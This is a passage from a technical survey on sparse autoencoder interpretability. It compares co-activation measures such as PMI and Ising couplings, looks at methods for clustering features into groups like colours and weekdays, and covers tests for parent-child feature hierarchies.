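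PMI also exaggerates rare coincidences. If two features each fire only once in a sample of a million tokens, both on the same token, their PMI is 13.8, the highest value possible in that sample. Linguists face the same underlying problem when they count word pairs. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* points out that word pairs that never occur in even a very large corpus can together have a substantial probability.

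### Couplings in an Ising model

A third feature can distort all the measures based on firing. Suppose "red" and "blue" fire independently among the 10,000 colour tokens and therefore fire together on 100 of them. If they were independent across the whole text, they would be expected to fire together only once, so their PMI is 4.6, a strong positive association that arises only because both features depend on "colour".

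Bhalla and colleagues try to separate such indirect associations from direct ones with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature gets a value $s_i$ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns a probability to every pattern of active and inactive features:

$$P(s)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_i s_j\Big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fields $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires, so a feature that is active almost everywhere gets a large field and needs no strong links to other features. The couplings $J_{ij}$ describe the remaining interactions. The Ising model has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same firing rate for each feature and the same joint firing rate for each pair, so it adds the least structure beyond those rates.

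The role of the couplings is easier to see from the odds that feature $i$ is active, given the state of all the others:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2h_i+2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j$$

Switching feature $j$ from off to on changes this value by $4J_{ij}$. A negative coupling means $j$ makes $i$ less likely when everything else stays the same, which is how the model represents exclusion. A coupling of zero means the two features are independent given the states of all the others. Some papers, such as *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection for Ising Networks* (Marsman, Huth and colleagues, 2022), code inactive features as 0 instead of −1, which makes their couplings four times as large.

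In a model of just "red", "blue" and "colour", the quantity $4J$ for "red" and "blue" is their log odds ratio among the colour tokens:

$$4J=\log\frac{n_{\text{both}}\;n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{only red}}\;n_{\text{only blue}}}$$

The table applies the measures to the running example for three possible joint counts.

| Measure for "red" and "blue" | 0 joint firings | 1 joint firing | 100 joint firings |
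|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-activation | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of on/off values | −0.001 | 0 | 0.10 |
| PMI | −∞ | 0 | 4.6 |
| $4J$, with "colour" in the model | −∞ | −4.8 | 0 |

If the features fire together once, they appear independent by PMI and correlation, while the coupling is strongly negative. If they fire together 100 times, PMI and correlation are positive and the coupling is zero. The coupling uses the colour tokens as its context, so the problem of a parent that is merely the union of its children also affects it.

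If the model contained only "red" and "blue", $4J$ would be close to their PMI, because both features are rare. The advantage over PMI therefore comes from the other features in the model, and leaving some out to save time may remove it. Without "colour", the value of $4J$ for 100 joint firings rises from 0 to 4.8. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* similarly notes that an unobserved neuron creates interactions among the neurons it is linked to, including three-way interactions that a pairwise model has no terms for. The pairwise model still fitted a network of 40 neurons very well.

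An Ising model does not always fit the data. *Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex* (2018) reports that the model described inhibitory neurons fairly well but failed for excitatory neurons, greatly overestimating how often they fired together. A researcher can run the same check on SAE features by comparing how many are active at once in the fitted model and in the data.

That study also found many negative couplings between inhibitory and excitatory neurons, which is consistent with inhibitory cells suppressing excitatory ones. In a ReLU SAE, a negative coupling between "red" and "blue" does not mean that one suppresses the other, because the encoder computes each separately from the same activation vector. Firing statistics also don't show what happens when a researcher steers the model by changing a feature's activation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that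 each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept by correlational measures, but steering with a single feature generally affected many.

### Fitting the couplings of a large dictionary

The direct way to fit an Ising model is to choose the fields and couplings that make the observed patterns most probable. This requires computing $Z$, a sum over all $2^c$ patterns of $c$ features, which is impossible for a dictionary of thousands. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each feature's probability given the states of all the others. Each of these probabilities has the form of a logistic regression and does not involve $Z$. *Sparsity-Constraint Optimization via Splicing Iteration* (2024) explains that the pseudo-likelihood is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in an optimum that is only local, and that with enough data, maximising it recovers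 the right couplings if each variable interacts with only a few others.

To keep the number of couplings small, Bhalla and colleagues follow a procedure called IsingFit. *Network analysis to identify symptoms clusters and temporal interconnections in oncology patients* describes how it works on medical data. Each variable is regressed on all the others with an L1 penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The strength of the penalty is the one that minimises the extended Bayesian information criterion:

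$$\text{EBIC}=-2\ell+m\log n+2\gamma\,m\log(c-1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the regression, $m$ is the number of non-zero coefficients, $n$ is the number of observations and $c$ is the number of variables. The parameter $\gamma$ controls the extra penalty for having many candidate variables, and Bhalla and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables. A model of 38 cancer symptoms has 741 parameters, according to *Network Analysis of the Multidimensional Symptom Experience of Oncology*, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million couplings. Storing these couplings as a full matrix with four bytes per entry takes 4.3 gigabytes. If 64 features are active per token and the program skips the inactive ones, computing all the predictions for a million tokens takes about 2 trillion multiplications. That is manageable on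 modern hardware, although fitting the model takes many such passes for each penalty strength tested.

The amount of text may be a tighter limit. With a million tokens and 32,768 features, the EBIC penalty is about 24 for each extra coefficient, so a coupling must raise the log-likelihood by about 12 to be included. If "red" and "blue" never fire together, a negative coupling raises the log-likelihood by roughly the number of joint firings that the rest of the model predicts. If that number is below about 12, the procedure will set the coupling to zero even if the exclusion is complete.

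Positive couplings are much easier to detect than negative ones. If the model predicts one joint firing without a coupling and ten occur, adding the coupling raises the log-likelihood by about 14, which is enough to detect it. The fit therefore needs much less text to find rare features that fire together than to find rare features that exclude each other. A coupling of zero between two rare features often means only that there was too little text.

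### Exclusion by construction

Even when two features clearly fire together much less often than chance predicts, the cause may be trivial. Each position in a text holds one token, so features that each respond to a different single token can never fire together. *The Geometry of Concepts* notes that many early-layer features respond to single tokens. A feature for the token "red" therefore excludes an unrelated feature for "Tuesday" as completely as it excludes one for "blue".

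Counting over longer stretches of text helps separate these cases. *The Geometry of Concepts* counts two features as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens. A million tokens make about 3,900 blocks, and 1,000 activations of "red" scattered at random would fall into about 880 of them. Two unrelated features that each fire this often would share about 200 blocks by chance, which is enough to detect more or less overlap than expected. "Red" and "blue" should share more than 200, since texts that mention one colour often mention others, while "red" and "Tuesday" should stay near 200. However, "red" and "paint" would also exclude each other on individual tokens and share many blocks, so this pattern alone does not show that two features are values of the same concept.

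The fixed budget of a TopK SAE creates exclusion as well. If exactly $k$ of $c$ features fire on every token, their on/off values always add up to $k$, and the variance of that sum is zero. For features with equal firing rates, and therefore equal variance $v$, this means

$$0=c\,v+c(c-1)\,\overline{\text{cov}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\bar r=-\frac{1}{c-1}$$

where $\overline{\text{cov}}$ and $\bar r$ are the average covariance and correlation over all pairs. With 32,768 features the average correlation is −0.00003. In terms of counts, a budget of 64 reduces the joint firings of an average pair by about one in 64, which is far too little to explain strong exclusion. The effect can be much larger for particular pairs, such as "red" and an "orange" feature that narrowly misses the budget on red tokens.

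The budget can also disrupt the Ising fit. When exactly $k$ features are active, the states of the other features determine whether a given feature is on, so strong negative couplings between all pairs would predict every feature perfectly. The L1 penalty discourages this solution, but a BatchTopK SAE avoids the problem more directly because the number of active features varies from token to token.

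Near-duplicate features may compete for the same tokens. Costa and colleagues built an SAE around matching pursuit, an algorithm that selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution from the activation vector before selecting the next. The remainder is at right angles to the selected feature's direction, so a second feature with almost the same direction can explain little of it and usually stays off. They measured overlap by summing the absolute cosines between one feature and a group of others. By this measure, the matching-pursuit dictionaries had more overlap overall than those of standard SAEs, but less among features that were active together. Two similar "red" features might therefore exclude each other in a matching-pursuit SAE but fire together in a standard one.

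A feature can also stop being active when the text becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts containing a noun with the same prompts after adding an adjective, and examines the features that are active only without the adjective. If a "ball" feature is inactive on "red ball", it will seem to exclude a feature for red balls, even though both texts mention a ball.

Some features appear mutually exclusive only because of the activation threshold used to count them. To reduce noise, Clarke and colleagues counted a feature in GPT-2 small as active only above a strength of 1.5, and *The Geometry of Concepts* used a threshold of 1. An "orange" feature that fires at 0.8 on every red token would never count as firing with "red" under either threshold. Special tokens can instead make features appear more related than they are. Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation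 in Gemma 2 2B that came from the marker at the beginning of each text, so they excluded special tokens from their counts.

### Five measures on colours, days and temperature

Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation, correlation of magnitudes, PMI and Ising couplings on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B. They used labelled data to choose the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature). For each measure, they made a nine-by-nine table of similarities between these features and looked for high values within a concept and low values between concepts.

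Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly. Correlation and decoder cosines both failed to recover the groups. The discussion of the results does not cover how well PMI did. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the features of a manifold belong together because of when they fire, and that their directions give little information about the grouping.

The test is small, with only nine of its 36 pairs within a concept, and the authors judged the tables by eye. They also already knew that each feature was relevant to its concept. Recognising such groups is much easier than finding them among 32,768 features, where millions of unrelated pairs may look associated by chance. Colours, weekdays and temperatures are also far apart in meaning, so the test does not show whether any measure could separate colours from, say, fabrics.

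Conditional co-activation succeeded, which suggests that the test involved little exclusion. This measure is high only for features that fire together, so the three features chosen for a concept must often have been active on the same tokens. That agrees with the authors' view that current SAEs dilute manifolds over overlapping features, but it doesn't show how well the couplings detect groups whose members exclude one another.

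Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data give some reason for doubt. The couplings matched the 48 known manifolds most clearly when the SAE activated about 8 to 16 features per data point. With fewer active features, where they expected tiling, the groups were much fainter, partly because unrelated manifolds shared features. They still used the couplings to search a whole dictionary for groups, and the groups they found included colours.

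## Clustering features into candidate groups

A similarity measure gives one number for each pair of features, but a group such as the colours may have eight or more members. To find such groups, researchers build a graph in which each feature is a point and each link records how similar two features are, then divide the graph into clusters. A cluster is only a candidate group, because its members may be values of one concept or may just share a topic.

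### From a dictionary to a plot

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a dictionary and a layer. Early layers have many features for single tokens, and late layers mostly prepare the next word, so most searches use a layer in between.
2. Drop dead features, which never fire and have meaningless directions, and very dense ones, which fire together with almost everything.
3. Compute the similarity between the remaining features and build the graph.
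4. Divide the graph into clusters.
5. Rebuild the activations from one cluster $G$ alone, skipping tokens on which none of its features fire:

$$\hat{x}_G=\sum_{i\in G} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

6. Plot the rebuilt activations, usually with PCA, and check which tokens they come from.

The second step can remove the features of interest. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, kept only features that fired on 0.1% to 98% of their tokens. The average feature in Bussmann and Leask's widest GPT-2 dictionary fires on less than 0.05% of tokens, so a 0.1% minimum would remove at least half of its features, probably including many for single colours.

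The fifth step separates the candidate concept from everything else represented on a token. In "the red ball", it would keep the colour and discard the grammar. But the rebuilt activations also reflect how the SAE has divided the concept. If exactly one colour feature fires on each token, every rebuilt activation is a multiple of that feature's decoder direction. The plot then shows a separate ray for each feature, even if the model's own activations fill a complete circle.

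For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions. The projection recovered the continuous shapes more faithfully than the rebuilt activations did.

### Clusters of decoder directions

Engels and colleagues developed most of this procedure in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To find concepts that need more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle, they clustered features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

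They reasoned that the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to cover such a concept with many features, and that neighbouring features point in similar directions. On an artificial circle, an SAE with two features had a sparsity loss of 1.93, compared with about 1.27 for SAEs with ten.

The simplest version of the method links two features if their cosine exceeds a threshold, and a cluster contains every feature reachable through these links. In the earlier example of eight colours with a shared "colour" component, neighbouring hues on the circle have a cosine of 0.85, while red and cyan have a cosine of 0. A threshold of 0.5 still puts all eight in one cluster, because a chain of neighbours connects red to cyan.

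On a simplex, every pair of features has a cosine of 0.43, so the same threshold leaves all eight features separate. A threshold of 0.4 would join them, but it would also link unrelated features across the dictionary. Clustering by decoder cosine therefore finds a tiled manifold more easily than a categorical variable.

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a fixed number of clusters while cutting as few strong links as possible. They divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye. In three clusters, the rebuilt activations formed a circle, with the days of the week, the months, or the years of the 20th century arranged in order around it.

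The first principal component mostly reflected how strongly the features fired. Days and months formed circles in the second and third components, and years in the third and fourth. The overall shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also reports structure beyond a flat circle for days and months in the word representations it examines, where the months follow a wave along a third component.

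Spectral clustering was difficult to run on the 65,536 features of an SAE for Mistral 7B, so the researchers linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found days and months, but no other clear example. In Mistral, "weekend" tokens lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" tokens between December and January.

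Engels and colleagues found only five circles among about 2,500 inspected clusters, and they do not know why. The models may have few such concepts, the clustering may miss them, or their shapes may be recognisable only in more than two dimensions.

### Two tests for an irreducible feature

To avoid relying on plots alone, Engels and colleagues defined when a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into simpler parts. Take the cloud of points that the feature produces, and rotate and shift it so that its coordinates fall into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation and shift gives either of these results:

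- The parts are statistically independent, in which case the feature is separable. Latitude and longitude are the authors' example.
- The cloud is a mixture of two sets of points that do not overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Their example is dog breeds placed at the corners of a simplex.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close the cloud comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band:

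$$S(f)=\min I(a;b)$$

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big)$$

Here $v$ sets the orientation of the band, $c$ sets its position, and $\epsilon$ (0.1 in the paper) sets its relative width. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M$.

The mixture index can in principle distinguish the two explanations of the colour features. On a simplex, the other seven colours all have the same value along the direction that separates red from the rest. If all eight are equally common, one band contains seven of them and $M$ is 0.875. With eight points evenly spaced on a circle, no band of this width contains more than two, so $M$ is 0.25. An irreducible feature in this sense is therefore a manifold, and a purely categorical group counts as reducible.

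The distinction is weaker in practice because the researchers computed both indices on pairs of principal components and averaged the results. Projected onto two components, the corners of a simplex appear as eight scattered points, and a narrow band may contain only a few of them. A categorical variable can then have almost as low a mixture index as a circle.

The weekday cluster in GPT-2 had a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits in the plane where its circle was visible. Both values fall between those of an artificial mixture (0.64 and 0.37 bits) and an artificial irreducible shape (0.18 and 2.68 bits).

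The researchers then ranked all 1,000 clusters by $(1-M)\cdot S$. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so a researcher would have found all three circles by inspecting the top 28 clusters. The ranking depends on how one combines the indices, and under another rule months fell to 105th.

### Whether the models use the circles

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as expected from guessing, although its SAE had produced both circles.

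For Llama and Mistral, the researchers trained a linear map from the activation at the day or month token to a position on a circle. They moved this position to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this two-dimensional intervention affected the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about that other day or month.

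They repeated the experiment at layer 8 of Mistral with the plane from the SAE cluster. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. The SAE plane gave an average of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they reused both at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted circle gave 0.03. This is good evidence that Mistral uses the cluster's plane for this task.

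It is less clear that the whole circle has meaning. In Mistral, phrases about very early times on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and phrases about very late times moved it towards the next. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an activation along it at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day's average and quickly between averages. At layer 28, close to the output, the effect was smoother, which may explain why earlier steering experiments suggested a continuum.

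They also found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts to clock times. Shifting the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the direction from early to late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

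Ordinary text also left gaps between the days. Activations for the same day varied widely across about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a day. To remove the influence of the preceding words, the researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The results formed seven distinct clusters, with a scatter of 0.23 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

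Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that the model's scores for the weekday names account for much of the pattern in the steering results, and that weekdays are already discrete. They have not tested colour. They also cite work showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations. A cluster that produces a circle can therefore be a real group without being a continuous manifold.

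### Parallelograms and lobes

*The Geometry of Concepts* looks for larger arrangements in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of which is a parallelogram. The four vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form one if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Similarly, the step from "blue" to "light blue" might equal the step from "red" to "light red", which would connect two features in the blue family with two in the red family.

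To find such patterns, the researchers computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and clustered them with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They found mostly noise when they applied this search to SAE features. They examined the model's own activations for word pairs with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals, and found that unrelated properties, especially word length, distorted the shapes. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern".

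The parallelograms became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis. Some improvement is unsurprising, because this method keeps the directions that best separate known groups. The result concerns activations with known relations, so it provides little support for finding parallelograms among unlabelled SAE features.

At a larger scale, the researchers clustered features that fire in the same passages. They ran 50,000 documents through a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 features and counted how often features fired together in blocks of 256 tokens. They computed several similarity measures from these counts and applied spectral clustering. When they split the features into two clusters, which they call lobes, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English text was divided between a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for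 long scientific papers.

The researchers formed the lobes without using decoder directions, so they could test whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They first compared the lobes with clusters based on cosine similarity, then trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The phi coefficient, the correlation of on/off values, gave the best agreement in both tests. Its result was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels in the first test, and 74 above that for random directions in the second.

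These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two kinds of cluster match. With thousands of features, even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also far too broad to separate colours from other English words.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom work at a finer scale, counting how often features fire together on single tokens and comparing them by Jaccard similarity. Their clusters contain features that fire on the same token, so one can interpret the members jointly as a subspace in which each token has a position. This suits groups whose features overlap, but colour features that never fire together have a Jaccard similarity of zero, the same as unrelated features that never fire on the same token.

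### Clusters of Ising couplings

The Ising pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues can in principle find both features that fire together and features that exclude each other. In the full sequence they describe for their artificial data, they fit the couplings $J$ and take the absolute values, so that a strong negative coupling links two features as closely as a strong positive one. They then apply Louvain community detection, which looks for sets of features with more links among themselves than chance would produce and doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

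The couplings have an advantage for grouping exclusive features that share a parent. In the earlier example, the model predicts 100 joint firings of "red" and "blue" once it accounts for "colour", so fitting the observed count of zero requires a strong negative coupling. For "red" and an unrelated, equally common "Tuesday" feature, it predicts only about one joint firing, so the penalty on weak couplings removes the link. The graph can therefore connect "red" to "blue" without connecting "red" to every other token it excludes, provided that the dictionary contains a working "colour" feature.

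Finally, Bhalla and colleagues check each cluster by applying PCA to its feature activations and looking for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which a low-dimensional manifold should produce. This check can reject the groups that negative couplings find. For example, if eight colour features fire one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, their activations vary by the same amount in seven directions, so there is no early drop. This is true whether the colours form a simplex or a circle, because the feature activations contain no information about the decoder directions. Projecting the original activations onto the group's decoder directions, as in the comparison for days and colours, would be a better check.

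They applied the pipeline to real data from one of their BatchTopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features. It recovered separate clusters for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already studied with labelled examples. It also produced a group they had not looked for, which seems to represent uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

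The new group shows why an unsupervised search is useful, but the evidence for this group is weaker than the evidence for the weekday plane in Mistral. Bhalla and colleagues present the pipeline as a way to generate hypotheses, and they report examples but no success rate. The three known concepts are among the nine for which they had labelled data.

They also call the approach unreliable, because many features respond to parts of several concepts and blur the co-activation pattern. They place current SAEs in the dilution regime, where they expect no well-defined clusters.

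### Clusters of token graphs

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compare features by the text around their activations. For each feature, they build a small graph of the 30 tokens that occur most often near its strong activations, linking tokens that occur together at least three times. They then use a kernel function to measure how similar the graphs are, and divide the features into ten clusters with k-means.

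The kernel labels each token by how strongly it co-occurs with the others, regardless of which token it is. Two features can therefore look similar because the texts they activate on have a similar structure, even if those texts share no words. This may help find features for code or lists, but it is a poor way to find features for colours.

The researchers tested the method on 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text in 13 styles. They labelled each feature by the kind of characters in its top tokens, such as letters or punctuation. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

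| Clustering by | Overall purity | Purity of clusters made up mainly of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0 (no such cluster) |
| Token histograms | 0.854 | 0.749 |

In the decoder clustering, punctuation and other symbols were the most common label in every cluster, so its purity of 0.754 is the share of all features with that label. Putting all 2,048 features into one cluster would give the same score. Token graphs improve on this high baseline by less than one percentage point, and only one of their clusters was mainly alphabetic, with barely half of its features having that label. Token histograms, which only count the tokens near each feature's activations, did better on every measure.

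The comparison also shows that two clusterings of the same features can have almost nothing in common. The clusterings from token graphs and from decoder cosines had an adjusted Rand index of 0.002, on a scale where identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

### Why the clusterings disagree

Each method links features by a different criterion, and none of these criteria is equivalent to belonging to one concept. Mutually exclusive features may have unrelated decoder directions. On the circle with a shared component, red and cyan are at right angles, and only a chain of intermediate hues connects them. If the SAE has no features for green, yellow, violet or magenta, the chain breaks on both sides and clustering by decoder direction will separate red from cyan.

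Features that co-occur may share only a topic. A feature for opening brackets and one for variable names both fire throughout computer code, so counting co-occurrences over spans of 256 tokens will group them, although they are not values of one property. Counting co-occurrences on single tokens avoids much of this problem but misses mutually exclusive features, since they don't fire on the same token.

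This is consistent with the strong statistical agreement between feature directions and firing patterns in *The Geometry of Concepts*, because that agreement concerns broad lobes, such as code and mathematics versus English. Features for code may well point in roughly similar directions on average, even if the differences between their directions give little information about which of them belong to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested much smaller groups, for colours, days and temperature, and decoder cosine failed to separate them.

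Engels and colleagues suggest combining cosine and Jaccard similarity by taking the larger of the two. This would link features that either point in similar directions or fire together. It would still not directly link red and cyan, because both values are zero for that pair.

### Choosing a method and checking the clusters

The choice of similarity measure should follow from the kind of group a researcher expects.

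| Target | Similarity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold whose neighbouring tiles point in similar directions | Decoder cosine, linking nearest neighbours | Loses part of the group where the chain breaks |
| Features that fire on the same token | Jaccard similarity | Misses exclusive features |
| Exclusive values of one concept | Ising couplings, with a parent feature included | Needs a great deal of text for rare features |
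| Topics or kinds of document | Phi coefficient over long blocks | Joins features that share only a topic |
| Surface forms, such as punctuation | Token histograms | Ignores meaning beyond the nearby words |

For colours, it makes sense to start with decoder cosine and the Ising couplings. Decoder cosine takes little compute and needs no text, and the Ising couplings can find hues that it leaves out. A group that appears in both is a stronger candidate, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

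A bad threshold is easy to recognise from the cluster sizes. When Engels and colleagues varied the cosine threshold for Mistral from 0.1 to 1, the weekday features were part of one enormous cluster at low thresholds, formed their own cluster in a middle range, and split into single features at high thresholds. Changing the number of nearest neighbours from two to four made little difference. A researcher without labels can run the same sweep and look for clusters that keep the same members over a range of thresholds.

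If a cluster includes every feature that can be reached through a chain of links, a single feature linked to two groups can merge them. For example, a feature for the word "orange" may be similar to both colour and fruit features. Removing the most connected features one at a time shows whether a large cluster depends on one of these features.

With spectral clustering or k-means, the number of clusters determines the average cluster size, so the average size doesn't show whether that number was a good choice. The 1,000 clusters for GPT-2 contain about 25 features on average, whether or not the model's concepts come in groups of that size. If the number of clusters is too low, a cluster combines unrelated concepts, and the first principal components mainly separate those concepts. A plot of these components might show colours on one side and fabrics on the other.

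If the number of clusters is too high, a concept's features are split across several clusters, and a plot of one cluster shows only part of the concept's shape. For example, if a circle of hues runs from red to yellow and resumes at blue, the features for green and cyan are probably elsewhere in the dictionary. The first place to look for them is among the features most similar to those at the edges of the gap.

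## Finding parent and child features in a trained dictionary

Clustering can put "colour" and "red" in the same group, but it does not show that red is a special case of colour. To find this relationship, a researcher looks for pairs in which the parent feature is active wherever the child is, and in other places too. A very common feature can pass this test as the parent of an unrelated feature, and SAE training often makes true parents fail it.

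### Coverage compared with chance

The usual test is activation coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the proposed parent is also active. In the earlier sample of a million tokens, "colour" is active on 10,000 tokens and "red" on 1,000, all among those 10,000. Colour covers all of red's activations, but red covers only a tenth of colour's, so the test identifies colour as the parent.

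Coverage is hard to interpret without the parent's base rate, the share of all tokens on which the parent fires. A feature active on 20% of tokens covers about 20% of any unrelated feature's activations by chance, while the colour feature would cover only 1%. Dividing coverage by the base rate gives the lift, whose logarithm is the pair's PMI.

Colour has a lift of 100 for red. A parent active on 20% of tokens cannot have a lift above 5, even with perfect coverage. Lift is the same in both directions, so it measures whether two features are associated but not which is more general. A search for parents therefore needs both coverage and lift.

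Rare features also cause false positives. If a feature fires only five times in the sample, an unrelated feature with a base rate of 20% also fires all five times with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.03%. In a dictionary of 24,576 features that each fired five times, about eight would look like perfect children of that unrelated feature by chance. With ten activations each, the expected number falls below 0.01. Activations within one passage are not independent, so it is safer to require more than ten.

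### Feature families

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such counts to build hierarchies of features. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, vectors that each summarise an entire text, instead of on activations at single tokens. The texts were abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. An abstract can cover several topics, so sibling features have a real chance of firing together, unlike features for different words on a single token.

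A feature family, in their terms, is a frequent parent feature with several rarer children. They find families in six steps:

1. Keep only features with a reliable label, meaning that a language model can use the label to predict which abstracts activate the feature.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts $C_{ij}$ that activate both features, and divide by the number $f_i$ that activate feature $i$. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable:

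$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{f_i+\epsilon}$$

3. Drop all links with a value below 0.1.
4. Build the maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links without forming any loops.
5. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. A feature with no incoming link, together with everything reachable from it, is a family, and it may contain smaller families.
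6. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and search again, for three passes in total. Discard near-duplicates, which are families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

When $i$ is the rarer feature of a pair, the normalised count is its coverage by the other feature. In the smallest dictionary, 16 of 3,072 features are active on each abstract, so the average feature has a base rate of 0.5%. The threshold of 0.1 is therefore about 19 times the value expected by chance. But a feature active on more than 10% of abstracts would pass the threshold with most unrelated features.

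The spanning tree also discards some true links. "Red wine" may belong under both "red" and "drinks", but if those two are already connected by another route, keeping both links would close a loop, and the tree drops the weakest link in the loop. The repeated passes can recover some of these overlapping families. The fifth step turns every remaining link into a parent and a child, so when two features merely share a topic, it wrongly makes the more frequent one the parent.

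O'Neill and colleagues expect child features to fire with their parent but rarely with each other, a pattern that combines hierarchy with mutual exclusion. To measure this, they divide the average co-occurrence of parent and child by the average co-occurrence of two children. The table gives typical values.

| Abstracts | Active / total features | Family size | Parent–child to child–child ratio | Share of features in a clearly interpretable family |
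|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 / 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 / 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 / 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 16 / 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Computer science | 32 / 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Computer science | 64 / 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 41% |

Even a ratio of 11 can arise without exclusion, if the children fire independently of each other. If each child fires on a share $s$ of the parent's activations, two independent children fire together on a share $s^2$, and the ratio is $1/s$. For example, ten colours that each fire independently on a tenth of the "colour" activations would have a ratio of 10. The ratio is therefore evidence of exclusion only if it is well above $1/s$ for that family. In the largest computer science dictionary, the ratio is 1.22, so siblings fire together almost as often as they fire with their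 parent, which does not fit the expected pattern.

Many of the families have a shared meaning. A language model wrote one description for each family and then used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the dictionary. Families with low scores seemed to be mostly spurious. The parent–child ratio was only weakly correlated with a family's interpretability, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

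O'Neill and colleagues also followed the method of Engels and colleagues and plotted embeddings rebuilt from one family of features at a time. Documents that activate only one member of a family fell on straight lines, so they concluded that the families are not manifolds. This evidence is weak, because rebuilt activations form such lines whenever only one feature of a group is active.

One can also find parents by matching each feature of a large dictionary to the closest decoder direction in a smaller one. This method also produces false positives. In the astrophysics dictionaries, features for Lyman break galaxies and for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models both matched a feature for luminous blue variables. The three concepts have little in common except similar abbreviations (LBG, LTB and LBV).

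### Why a true parent stops firing

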